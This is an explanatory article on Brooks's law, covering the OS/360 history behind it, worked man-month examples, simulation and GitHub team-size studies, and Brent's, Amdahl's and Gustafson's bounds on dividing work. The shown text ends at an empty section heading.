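# Brooks's law and the limits of dividing intellectual work

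## What does Brooks's law say?

Brooks's law is the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The American computer scientist Fred Brooks ran one of the largest programming projects of the 1960s at IBM, and afterwards tried to work out why it had gone so badly. He published the law in 1975, in a book of essays that software developers still read. The name now also refers to the wider idea that some intellectual work can't be finished sooner by adding people, because each step needs the result of the one before.

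### OS/360 and the book

In 1964 Brooks became manager of Operating System/360 (OS/360), the software for IBM's new System/360 family of computers. He had already managed the development of the machines, and found managing the software quite different. At its peak the software project occupied more than 1,000 people, including clerks, secretaries and machine operators, and Brooks thought it had probably taken 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966. (A man-year is the work one person does in a year, and a man-month is the work one person does in a month.) In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) conceded that the product was late, used more memory than it should have and cost several times the estimate. He meant the book as a belated reply to Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, who had asked him why programming is hard to manage.

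Brooks remembered one decision as a "multimillion-dollar mistake". He had to choose who would write the specifications, the documents that define what the system does for its users. The manager of architecture had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program had 150 people who would otherwise sit idle, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, no sooner than the ten would have, and wrote worse specifications. He estimated that the muddled design added a year to debugging. The mistake here was giving a large group a job that suited a small one, whereas Brooks's law is about adding people to a project that is already late.

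The trade magazine *Datamation* published Brooks's law in December 1974, slightly before the book came out, in an extract, Brooks (1974), *The Mythical Man-Month*. The extract contains the familiar wording: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks did not present the law as exact, and he introduced it with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", which later accounts sometimes change to "an outrageous oversimplification".

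### Why people and months do not trade evenly

Managers in Brooks's day estimated software projects in man-months, and many still do. The unit works for estimating cost, since ten people for one month cost about as much as one person for ten months. But using it to set a delivery date assumes that ten people also make as much progress in one month as one person makes in ten. That would be true if only the total work mattered, meaning the time one worker would need to do every step alone. Brooks argued that the effect of adding workers depends on the task, and he sketched four curves of completion time against number of workers. The curves are illustrations and are not based on measurements.

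Reaping wheat and picking cotton can be divided perfectly among workers. Ten pickers don't need to talk to each other, and they can clear a field in one month that would take one picker ten months. The speed-up, the time one worker needs divided by the time the team needs, is ten.

Pregnancy cannot be divided. It takes nine months however many women are assigned to it, so the speed-up stays at one. Its duration is set by its serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Engineers also call this the critical path, or the span. Brooks thought that many software tasks behave like this because debugging is sequential. A programmer often cannot see the next fault until the last one is fixed.

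Other tasks can be divided, but the people doing the parts have to communicate with each other. Some of their effort goes into coordination instead of the task: dividing the work, talking, waiting, resolving conflicts and joining the results. Adding people still brings the finish date forward, but by less than it would if people and months were interchangeable.

In the worst case, nearly every part of the job affects the others. The completion time falls as the first few people join, flattens out, and then rises because each newcomer adds more coordination than labour. Brooks placed large software systems in this category. In his example, one programmer slows down a function, knowing from statistics that other programs will rarely call it, while a colleague designs a major part of the system that depends critically on that function's speed. Unless they talk, neither discovers the problem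 until the parts fail to work together.

Brooks's rule of thumb for schedules was to allow a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing components and a quarter for testing the whole system. So if extra programmers halved the coding time, they would save only a twelfth of the schedule. Testing takes up half the schedule, and Brooks considered it the stage whose tasks most need to be done in sequence. Because it comes last, trouble tends to stay hidden until delivery is close. He blamed the trouble on schedulers' optimism in assuming that every task will go well, even though a big project involves many tasks done one after another. If ten such tasks each have a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them will is about 35%. A manager who discovers the trouble near the end and recruits more people is adding them when the remaining work is hardest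 to divide.

### What it costs to add people

For the 1995 edition, Brooks summarized his chapters as numbered propositions. *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1995) lists three ways new people increase total effort: dividing the work again, training, and extra communication.

Training is the easiest to estimate. Every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Some of that effort comes from the experienced people who teach them. The 1974 extract has two estimates from Brooks's contemporaries. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories thought that a large project could grow by about 30% a year before the strain damaged its informal ways of working. F. J. Corbató of MIT told managers of long projects to expect 20% staff turnover a year, so such a project has to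 train people even when it is not growing.

The effort added by redividing the work is harder to estimate. If a team of three has divided a job into three parts and then grows to five people, someone has to redivide the job into five. Some finished work no longer fits the new division, and there are more connections between parts to test.

Communication gets most of the attention. If every part of a job must be coordinated separately with every other part, the effort grows with the number of pairs, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs, ten make 45, and fifty make 1,225. To see how this could cancel out the benefit of adding people, suppose every pair is in regular contact and each pair's contact takes 2% of both people's working week. The 2% is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it.

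| People | Possible pairs | Share of each person's week spent on contact | Work the team gets done, in full-time people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 8% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 18% | 8.2 |
| 25 | 300 | 48% | 13.0 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 98% | 1.0 |

On these numbers, the team of 25 gets more done than the team of ten, though each member contributes much less. The team of 50 spends nearly all its time communicating.

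Real teams of fifty do not behave like this, because the formula counts possible channels, not actual conversations. Brooks wrote that there "may be communication" across interfaces, and that the purpose of organisation is to reduce how much communication a project needs. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Fowler (2026), in *Mythical Man Month*, attributed the law to communication but overstated this growth by calling it exponential. The number of possible groups of any size does grow exponentially, as Brooks also noted. Ten people can form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more.

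How many of those channels a team uses depends a good deal on how it shares information. On OS/360, every programmer had a personal copy of the project workbook, which held all the specifications and memoranda. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and programmers had about 150 pages of changes to file each day. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed instead that programmers should see precisely defined interfaces to other people's parts, but not their inner workings. Brooks called this a recipe for disaster in 1975, but by 1995 he fully agreed with Parnas.

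### A 12 man-month job that falls behind

In the worked example in *The Mythical Man-Month*, three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 man-months, with a milestone planned for the end of each month. They reach the first milestone after two months, so they have spent 6 man-months on work that should have taken 3.

Suppose only this stage was harder than expected. Then 9 man-months of work remain with two months to go. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two recruits to make five.

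The recruits have to learn the job, and one of the three experienced people has to teach them. If this takes a month, the recruits and their teacher use 3 man-months on something that was not in the estimate, while the other two complete 2 man-months of the job. At the end of month three, 7 man-months of work remain and there is one month left. Five people can do only 5 man-months of work in that time, so training alone makes the project miss its date.

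It is less clear that the recruits have made things worse. The original three would need three more months for the remaining 9 man-months and would finish at the end of month five. Five trained people would do 7 man-months of work in 1.4 months and finish at about month 4.4. If training were the only delay, hiring would have brought the date forward by more than half a month. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, however, the project ends up just as late as if nobody had joined. For that to happen, the team would have to lose about 3 more man-months, a quarter of the original estimate, to dividing the work again and to longer testing. Brooks did allow for such losses, writing that "substantially more than 7 man-months" would remain, but he gave no figure. A loss of 3 man-months seems plausible for a small job that goes from three parts to five, but that is a guess, and the losses would have to be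 larger still for the project to finish later, as Brooks's law requires.

The date of the hire also matters. At the end of month three, the enlarged team has 7 man-months of work left, while the original three would have had 6. But it now does five man-months of work a month instead of three, so if we count only the time lost to training, it catches up halfway through month four. Recruits who arrive with six weeks of work left barely make up for that lost time, while those who arrive with a year left have most of that year to do so.

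If training were the only overhead, the manager would have to add four people instead of two to meet the original date. Two of the old team would do 2 man-months of work in month three, leaving 7 man-months for seven people in month four. But a team of seven has 21 possible pairs, compared with 3 in the old team, and Brooks warned that organising it is a different kind of problem. The manager would also have to divide the work seven ways, so even four recruits would not be enough. Brooks advised setting a new date that allows plenty of time, or openly cutting the job down before the team does so quietly by skimping on design and tests.

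Brooks also described a worse case, in which all four estimates were too low by half, and left most of the calculation to the reader. Here 18 man-months of work remain after month two, so three people would need six more months and would finish at month eight. The tempting remedy is to add six people, bringing the team to nine. Suppose that the three experienced people do nothing but train recruits during month three. The nine then have 18 man-months of work ahead of them and, if nothing else goes wrong, finish at month five. To finish later than month eight, they would have to lose more than 27 man-months to reorganising, testing and talking, which is more than the 24 that the whole job originally needed. *The Mythical Man-Month* treats this later finish as beyond doubt. The arithmetic supports that only if coordination takes up a very large amount of time, and only evidence from real projects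 can show whether it does.

### Three claims under one name

People now use the name "Brooks's law" for at least three claims: that adding people late in a project delays it, that larger teams produce less per person, and that some work includes steps that must be done in order, which sets a minimum time that no amount of staffing can reduce. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, and they need different kinds of evidence.

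Brooks worded his law as a claim that adding people to a late project causes further delay. Testing it means comparing the date a late project finished with the date it would have finished without the new people, but nobody observes the second date. Comparing late projects that added staff with late projects that did not is not enough either, because managers are likely to send help to the projects in the most trouble.

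Testing the claim about output per person requires comparing teams of different sizes doing similar work. Lower output per person does not imply delay, since the team of ten in the table above does less per head than the team of five but still gets far more done. Brooks reported figures from Joel Aron of IBM, who studied nine large systems. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per man-year where there were very few interactions among people and parts, 5,000 where there were some, and 1,500 where there were many. But systems with many interactions are probably also harder to write, whoever writes them. Brooks saw the same difficulty in similar data from Bell Laboratories, and asked which was the cause and which the effect. He also thought a small team could be too slow for a large system. He estimated that ten programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one and with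 another factor of seven from easier communication, would still have needed ten years to build OS/360.

Serial depth is a property of the task and depends on which steps need the results of others. For example, another job of 12 man-months might begin with two months of design by one person, continue with three independent parts that each take one person three months, and end with one person testing the whole for a month. The total work is 2 + 9 + 1 = 12 months. The longest chain runs through the design, any one of the parts, and the test, so the serial depth is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 months. If coordination takes no time, three people finish in six months, a speed-up of two. If coordination adds a month to the schedule, they take seven and the speed-up falls to about 1.7. A manager who divides 12 by 3 and promises delivery in four months cannot keep that promise, even if coordination takes no time.

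Brooks concluded that the number of months depends on the sequential constraints, and the maximum number of people depends on the number of independent subtasks. A manager can plan with fewer people and more months, but not with more people and fewer months. This limit would remain even if training and communication took no time. It also gives no reason to expect that extra people will do harm. A fourth person on the six-month job who took up none of the others' time would not change the finishing date.

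## Is Brooks's law true of software teams?

The most direct way to test Brooks's law would be to add people to a random half of a set of late projects and compare the finishing dates. Managers have little reason to assign staff at random, so some researchers have simulated late projects instead. Others have measured how much code teams of different sizes write, which mainly tests whether larger teams produce less per person and gives only indirect evidence about lateness.

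### Simulations of late projects

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built the best-known simulation and published it as a book in 1991. They used system dynamics, which represents a project as a set of changing quantities, such as staff, finished tasks and undiscovered errors. The computer updates these in small time steps, so a decision to hire affects later progress, which affects later decisions to hire. In the simulation, newcomers start out less productive than experienced staff and take up some of the experienced staff's time. *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)* (Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif, 1992) describes a planning tool of the same kind, built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to examine trade-offs between cost, schedule and functionality.

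In a simulation that Brooks discussed in the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, adding people to a late project always made it cost more, but did not always make it finish later. Newcomers slowed the work at first and took weeks to make up for it, so adding them early was much safer than adding them late. Cost rises whenever the average person gets less done, but the project finishes later only if a newcomer reduces other people's output by more than he or she contributes before it ends.

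Richard Stutzke reached a similar result with a simpler model. He worked out the effort needed to absorb newcomers, including the time their mentors lose, and compared the model with a real project. That project had fallen behind schedule partway through, doubled its staff and still met its original date. We can't tell from one success how often adding people works, but it counts against the law as Brooks worded it.

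Brooks criticized both models for leaving out the effort of dividing the work again, which he had often found considerable. Stutzke also left out the extra communication in a larger team because he thought it a second-order effect, and Brooks could not tell how Abdel-Hamid and Madnick had handled it. Leaving out this extra work makes adding people look better than it is. In Brooks's own 12 man-month example, adding people would make the late project finish even later only if the extra work were large. Brooks stood by the law as the "best zeroth-order approximation to the truth", meaning the crude answer one starts from before making corrections.

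Pei Hsia, Chih-tung Hsu and David Kung studied the question in 1999 with another system dynamics model. According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, they also found that late additions always raise the cost, but that whether they cause delay depends on how strictly the tasks have to follow one another. The dependence on task order seems right, since a recruit can't help with a task that depends on someone else's unfinished work. But the simulation's results follow from its builders' assumptions about learning, teaching and the order of tasks, which may not match real projects.

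### When do recruits pay for themselves?

The Shape of Code blog post *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) treats training as an investment, in which the project gives up some work now in return for the recruits' work later. Whether the project gains more work than it gives up depends on how long the recruits take to learn, how much of other people's time they use, and how much time is left.

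Suppose a team of six experienced people is late, and the manager adds two recruits. The following numbers are invented:

- The recruits take two months to learn the job and produce nothing useful until then.
- Each recruit takes up half of one experienced person's time during those two months, so the team does 5 man-months of work a month instead of 6.
- Dividing the work again costs 1 man-month, once.
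- After training, the team of eight loses half a man-month every month to extra coordination, so it does 7.5 man-months of work a month.

If the original six needed four more months, 24 man-months of work would remain. The enlarged team does 10 of these in the first two months, which leaves 14, and dividing the work again adds one more. At 7.5 man-months a month, the remaining 15 take another two months. The project finishes on the same day as it would have with six people, but the manager has paid eight.

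| Months left without recruits | Months left with recruits | Change in finishing date | Man-months paid for, without and with recruits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 months later | 12 and 19.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.2 months later | 18 and 25.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | none | 24 and 32 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 0.8 months earlier | 48 and 57.6 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 1.6 months earlier | 72 and 83.2 |

The table reproduces the pattern Abdel-Hamid and Madnick found. The cost goes up in every row, but the project finishes later only if less than four months were left. The delays are fairly small. The worst in the table is about 12 days, while a team with a year to go finishes nearly seven weeks sooner because of the same decision.

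The break-even point depends heavily on how long the recruits take to learn the job. If they needed four months, the manager would have to add them more than seven months before the end. If they needed two weeks, adding them six weeks before the end would be enough. If extra coordination took 2 man-months every month, eight people would do no more work than six, and the team would never make up the work lost to training.

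This assumes that eight people can share the remaining work. If most of that work is testing that has to be done in sequence, the recruits will have little to do once they are trained, and the team members who trained them will still have lost that time.

### McConnell's objections

The software consultant Steve McConnell had often repeated Brooks's law before he decided it was wrong. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) describes a project planned to take 12 months. In month 11 the manager admits it will be late, adds two people and moves the release to month 14. The team releases the software in month 16, with fewer features than planned, and the developers blame the manager for breaking Brooks's law.

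McConnell questioned whether anyone could say the two recruits had made the project later. The new date was not based on a sound estimate, and nobody knows when the project would have finished without them. He cited a survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which the average business systems project overran its original schedule by 120%. At that rate, a project scheduled for 12 months would take about 26, so shipping in month 16 would be much better than average.

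McConnell also thought that managers usually misjudge how much time is left. He wrote that most project teams think they are 90% complete for the last half of their schedule. A manager who believes that release is three weeks away will not hire anyone, since three weeks is too short for training. Six months later the project is still unfinished, and recruits would have had plenty of time to become useful. McConnell therefore advised badly run projects to add staff. Well-run projects could add people even later, because their managers know how much work remains and their better designs and documents make the work easier to divide and teach.

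McConnell's last objection was to the time Brooks allowed for training. In Brooks's example, the recruits join a project that is only two months old and need a month to learn it. McConnell called this "absurdly conservative", since three people could hardly have produced so much in two months that it would take a month to explain.

The objection about estimates is good and applies to any story in which a project hired people and then finished late. But it applies equally to stories in which hiring seems to have worked, and McConnell offered no measurements of his own. His point about training is weaker. Brooks's recruits had to learn more than the work done so far, and a two-month-old project can use technology that takes much longer than two months to learn. McConnell's advice to badly run projects also fits poorly with what he wrote about well-run ones. If good documents and clean designs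 make recruits easy to train, then recruits are hardest to train in the badly run projects he told to go ahead and hire.

McConnell and Brooks disagreed less than the title of McConnell's article suggests. McConnell accepted that every project eventually reaches a point at which adding people does harm, and Brooks accepted in 1995 that adding people does not always cause delay. They disagreed about how early that point comes. By the figures in the table above, it comes four months before the end, which would make the law a reasonable warning near the end of a project but bad advice in the middle.

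A 2019 blog post in Communications of the ACM went further, listing Brooks's law among pieces of folk wisdom that solid evidence contradicts. It recommended a result that goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, and that McConnell later explained under the name "shortest possible schedule". According to this result, a project can shorten its schedule only up to a limit, but a manager who hasn't reached that limit may still benefit from adding staff.

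The consulting firm QSM looked for the effect in its database of finished projects. QSM's *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* found that large projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. Small projects with large teams finished on time or a little early compared with the industry, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Team size had larger effects on cost and quality. This fits the simulations, in which extra people reliably cost more and only sometimes cause delay. However, QSM compared projects by team size, and having a large team from the start is different from adding people to a late project. QSM itself thought it hard to tell whether Brooks's law was true.

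### Do larger teams write less code per person?

Open-source software seems at first to be a counterexample to Brooks's law. Anyone can read the code and propose changes, and some projects have thousands of contributors who have never met. In an essay from the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this idea "Linus's law" after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Raymond argued that people looking for bugs need to talk to whoever maintains the code but not to each other, so adding people does not add a conversation for every new pair.

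Brooks called debugging sequential, but this is compatible with Linus's law. A thousand users can look for faults at the same time, even if programmers have to fix them one by one. Linus's law is also about finding faults, whereas the large studies of open-source teams measure how much code those teams write.

These studies use the records that such projects keep of every change. Programmers save finished work as commits, which are batches of changes labeled with a name and a time. Many of these records are public on GitHub, a website that hosts millions of projects. Researchers can therefore count who was active in any week and how much they changed, although they have to decide what to count.

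Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of active developers. On average, output grew as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3. At that rate, doubling the group would multiply its output by about 2.5, so each person would get about a quarter more done. For the Apache Web Server, the exponent was about 1.5.

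The authors suggested two ways this could happen. Developers may prompt each other to act, for instance when a commit contains a mistake that someone else corrects, or adds a feature that others can build on. It could also happen without any cooperation, because a few people make most of the commits in most open-source projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them.

Suppose the chance that a developer makes more than r commits is proportional to 1/r^μ. If μ is less than 1, the most active person typically makes a substantial share of all the commits. In a group of c people, that person's total grows as c^(1/μ), and so does the group's. A value of μ = 0.75 would give the exponent of 4/3 even if every developer worked independently. In that case, adding people would only improve the chance of finding someone exceptional, without raising the output of existing staff.

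This can't be the whole explanation for Apache. Sornette and colleagues measured μ there at about 0.92, which predicts an exponent of about 1.1, but they observed 1.5. Another possibility is that some weeks are busier than others. Just before a release, more people contribute and each of them does more, which would produce an exponent above 1 even if working together made no one more productive.

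Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, came to the opposite conclusion. They studied 58 of the 100 projects most often copied by other users on GitHub, each with at least 50 developers over its history. The data included 581,353 commits by 30,845 people.

They measured output by counting the characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old version of the code into the new one. They rejected the number of commits as a measure, partly because commits vary enormously in size and partly because developers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts. They measured output over seven days, but counted as team members everyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days, because a developer who hasn't committed for longer than that has less than a 10% chance of returning.

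Output per team member fell as teams grew, in proportion to team size to the power of −0.86. At that rate, doubling a team would cut output per member by about 45% and raise the team's total output by only about 10%. Dividing the same output only among the people active that week gave an exponent of −0.36, which means doubling the team would cut output per active person by about 22%.

Much of the difference between 45% and 22% comes from counting inactive people as team members. Someone who fixes a typing error in February still counts as a member in November. A popular project collects many such people, and they lower the average without necessarily slowing anyone else down. Scholtes and colleagues repeated the analysis without developers who had made only one commit, and output per member still fell. But anyone with two commits in 295 days would still be counted, so the fall per active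 person is probably a better guide to what happens to the people doing the work.

They also looked for signs of coordination by drawing a network for each project that linked two developers whenever one changed a line the other had last edited. Links per developer tended to grow fastest in the projects where output per person fell most steeply. Zend Framework 2, a toolkit for building websites, had an exponent of −1.9. Any exponent below −1 means that total output falls as the team grows. This could happen because extra people do harm, or because a small team wrote most of the code early and the project later needed only small repairs from a large one.

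*Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer, 2019) reports that developers got significantly less done when editing someone else's code than when editing their own. The need to coordinate plausibly explains this, because they first have to work out what the other person meant.

### Why did the studies disagree?

Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that they and Scholtes and colleagues had studied different kinds of project. Of the 164 projects in Maillart and Sornette's earlier study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, and Scholtes and colleagues had excluded projects of that size. Maillart and Sornette now said that their result held only for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that above that, output grew roughly in proportion to team size.

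Maillart and Sornette also defended counting commits. Scholtes and colleagues had argued that n active developers must make at least n commits, so the total has to grow at least as fast as the team. Maillart and Sornette gave a counterexample in which the most active developer makes 10 commits and the others make progressively fewer. Five such developers make 32 commits in total, and 25 make only 86, although each of the 25 makes at least two.

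Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to settle the matter with a more careful sample, though the check was not independent, since three of the four authors had also written the 2015 study. From a database of more than 125 million GitHub repositories, they removed personal projects, abandoned projects, copies, and repositories without software. Most of the remaining projects had small teams, with 95,763 having two to four developers and only 28 having more than 871. A random sample would have contained almost no large teams, so they sorted the projects into ten size classes and drew up to 28 from each. Further checks left 201 projects, with more than 100,000 developers and 3 million commits.

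Then they measured output in eight ways. Some counted commits, changed lines or changed characters. Others depended on what the code contained, such as the number of functions or separate paths through the program. If the choice of measure had caused the disagreement, some of these should have risen with team size and others fallen, but all eight fell. Their estimates imply that doubling a team cuts output per person by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure.

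Gote and colleagues attributed the contradiction to samples with too many small teams and to a variable that earlier studies had left out, rather than to the choice between commits and characters. That variable is the number of colleagues whose code a developer edits. Developers who edit the code of more colleagues also tend to produce more, and this number rises with team size until a team has about 50 people. Among small teams, they argued, the rise can hide the harm done by size itself, so that larger teams appear more productive per person. When they compared teams with similar editing patterns, doubling team size cut output per person by 22% to 30%.

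These higher figures need some caution. A developer who writes a lot of code will touch more of other people's lines, so the number of colleagues may be a result of high output and not a cause of it. And if larger teams do lead people to work with more colleagues, and this helps them, a manager who doubles a team gets that benefit too. The range of 13% to 21% is closer to what the manager would see. Even at 30%, the top of the higher range, twice as many people would produce about 1.4 times as much code.

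There was weak evidence of a best team size. On two of the eight measures, output per person was highest in teams of 7 and 19 people, but these peaks disappeared after accounting for editing patterns.

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each group's method to the other group's projects, which neither group had done. The two methods gave different answers for the same projects, which suggests that the choice of projects does not explain the disagreement. The table shows how many projects had output that grew faster than team size.

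| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sornette's original method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's method without the filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's original method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Gut and Goldman discovered the filter in the second row only because they could not reproduce the published numbers without it. Sornette and colleagues had split each project into 250-day periods, fitted a slope to each, and averaged only the slopes that differed from zero at a strict level of statistical significance. A slope near zero means that adding developers hardly changes output. Such slopes usually fail the test, so the filter removed much of the evidence against the earlier study's conclusion. Without the filter, the average exponent fell by about 15%, which would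 bring 4/3 down to roughly 1.1. Gut and Goldman also found that the earlier study had counted the files changed in each commit rather than the commits, and one of its authors confirmed this.

Scholtes and colleagues' method was biased in the other direction. Many projects begin on GitHub when one or two people upload code they wrote elsewhere. In the records, a tiny team then appears to produce an enormous amount in a few days, which makes every later, larger team look unproductive. Leaving out the first 330 days more than doubled the number of projects in Sornette's sample in which output grew faster than the team.

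About half of the original gap remained after both corrections. Gut and Goldman did not test whether the length of the time windows explained the rest, but it could matter a good deal. Counting only the people active in the same five days makes busy weeks look like productive large teams, while counting everyone from the past 295 days fills large teams with people who have left. Scholtes and colleagues also tried counting only the people active in the same seven days, and output per person still fell, so the windows are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

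The evidence is most mixed for small teams. Gut and Goldman's review of earlier work includes a study by Murić and colleagues, who found that output grew faster than team size in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though less so beyond ten people. Teams did best when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally. Brooks had recommended a similar "surgical team", in which a few specialists write most of the code and everyone else supports them. For larger teams, correcting for early uploads weakens the evidence that output per person falls as teams grow, but it still falls in most of the large projects.

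Company data also tend to show lower output per person in larger teams. Scholtes and colleagues cite a study by Comstock and colleagues of more than 4,000 industrial projects, in which doubling the team did not halve the time. They also cite a study by Maxwell and colleagues of 99 European Space Agency projects, in which productivity fell as teams grew. But Lavazza and colleagues analysed another industrial dataset, described by Gut and Goldman, and mostly found no reliable effect of scale in either direction.

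### Why records of past projects cannot settle the law

None of the open-source studies tested whether adding people to a late project makes it later. Volunteer projects are quite different from a company project that adds two full-time programmers in the last weeks before a release. Most have no delivery date, and volunteers choose their own tasks and often leave after one contribution, so nobody has to spend a month training them.

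Successful open-source projects also attract contributors, which makes large teams look productive even if the newcomers add little. An older project may have many contributors and need only small changes, so its large team looks unproductive. Companies tend to send help to troubled projects, which makes added staff look harmful. These biases differ in direction, and nobody knows their sizes well enough to correct for them.

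Failed projects are mostly missing from the data. Scholtes and colleagues chose popular projects that were still active, Gote and colleagues required recent commits, and Sornette and colleagues acknowledged that their sample favoured survivors. If a project ever stopped because too many newcomers joined at once, these samples would probably not include it.

A large company could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which of its late projects get extra staff. A sudden hiring freeze might work almost as well if it kept some late projects from getting help for reasons unrelated to their progress. Either method would require many projects. Among the small teams that Gote and colleagues studied, output per person varied by a factor of about 10,000, and across their whole sample, team size alone explained at most 13% of the variation. If completion times vary even a fraction as much,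 a few dozen late projects would be too few to detect a 12-day delay.

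## Why can some work not be finished sooner by dividing it?

Projects are delayed both when people get in each other's way and when steps have to wait for other steps, and records of past projects don't separate the two causes. Computer scientists can study the waiting on its own because they can see from a program exactly which step uses which result. Their results for machines with many processors also apply to people if someone could list the job's steps in the same way.

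### Tasks as graphs

In computer science, a dependency graph has a dot for each step of a task and an arrow from each step to every later step that needs its result. The total work is the sum of the times for all the steps, and the serial depth is the time along the longest path of arrows. The graph of the 12-month job described earlier has five dots, and its longest path takes six months.

The total work and the serial depth set a minimum finishing time. A team of p workers can do at most p hours of work in an hour, so the job takes at least the total work divided by p. It also takes at least the serial depth, however large p is. The speed-up therefore can't be more than the total work divided by the serial depth, which is two for the 12-month job.

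They also set a maximum. In 1974 the mathematician Richard Brent published a bound that now carries his name. If W is the total work and D the serial depth, then

time with p workers ≤ D + (W − D)/p

The bound assumes that the workers are equally fast, that handing over a result takes no time, and that nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start.

Suppose a project has 1,000 hours of total work, including a chain of steps that must be done one after another and takes 100 hours. Ten workers can never finish in less than 100 hours, and if nobody sits idle while a step is available, they need at most 100 + 900/10 = 190. Say the other 900 hours consist of small steps that can be done in any order. If one person starts on the chain at once while the other nine share the small steps, they all finish after 100 hours. If all ten begin with the small steps, they finish those in 90 hours, but then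 one person needs another 100 hours for the chain while the other nine have nothing to do, so the project takes 190 hours.

| Workers | Shortest possible time (hours) | Longest time needed (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 280 |
| 10 | 100 | 190 |
| 20 | 100 | 145 |
| 100 | 100 | 109 |

The bound follows from counting two kinds of hour. In an hour when all p workers are busy, they get through p hours of work. In an hour when someone is idle, every step that was ready to start must already have a worker, including the next step on the longest remaining chain, so the remaining depth falls by an hour. That can happen at most D times. The team does at least one hour of work in each of those hours, which is why the formula divides W − D by p, and not W. Pollett (2015), in *More Multithreaded algorithms*, proves a looser version that ignores the work done in those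 hours and gives 200 hours for the example instead of 190.

The lecture notes *Work & Span* treat W/D, which is ten here, as the number of processors beyond which adding more does not help. This is exact only if the work is spread evenly over time. If the work comes in bursts, an eleventh worker can still save a few hours, but going from ten workers to a hundred saves at most 90 hours.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

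Few managers could draw the whole graph. Amdahl's law needs only one number, the serial fraction, which is the share of the total work that cannot be done at the same time as anything else. Gene Amdahl, who had been the chief architect of IBM's System/360, made the argument in 1967 to show that computers with many processors would disappoint. If the serial fraction is s, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

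As p grows, the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 1/s. A serial fraction of 5% limits any team to a speed-up of 20, and 10% limits it to 10. With a 10% serial fraction, ten workers achieve a speed-up of about 5.3, so the 1,000-hour project takes 190 hours. That time equals Brent's maximum because Amdahl assumed that all other work stops during the serial part. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that Amdahl's law also gives a rough upper limit on the speed-up of teams of AI agents.

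The serial fraction doesn't always reflect a long chain of dependent steps. If one person works through the 100-hour chain while nine others do the rest, no part of the job stops everyone else from working, so the serial fraction is zero. Amdahl's law would then predict that 1,000 workers could finish in an hour, although the chain still takes 100 hours. Serial depth is safer to plan with, if it is known.

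The best-known reply to Amdahl is Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with a 1,024-processor computer. It describes three physics simulations with serial fractions between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of about 110 to 200 for these simulations, but Sandia reported 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

The formula was not at fault. The Sandia team had given the larger machine larger problems. Gustafson argued that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. People who get a faster machine use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, and they let the program run for about as long as before. The extra work falls almost entirely on the part that divides well, while loading the program and other serial chores take no longer. If the serial part takes up a share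 s′ of the running time on the parallel machine, then

scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)p

This grows in a straight line with p and has no ceiling.

Suppose 100 hours of the 1,000-hour project are strictly serial, and ten workers take on ten times as much of the divisible part, 9,000 hours instead of 900. They finish in 100 + 900 = 1,000 hours. One worker would have needed 9,100, so the speed-up is 9.1. Amdahl's law gives the same result, because the serial part is only 1.1% of the total work in the bigger project. Shi (1996) made the general point in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are mathematically identical, and that people had argued over them because each uses a serial fraction measured on a different run.

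The reply helps only those who want a bigger result in the same time. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes that some users' problems don't grow, and that these users care only about solving the same problem sooner. The manager of a late software project is in the same position. Ten workers on the enlarged project would produce far more than one worker on the original, but they would finish on the same day.

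### When more workers get less done

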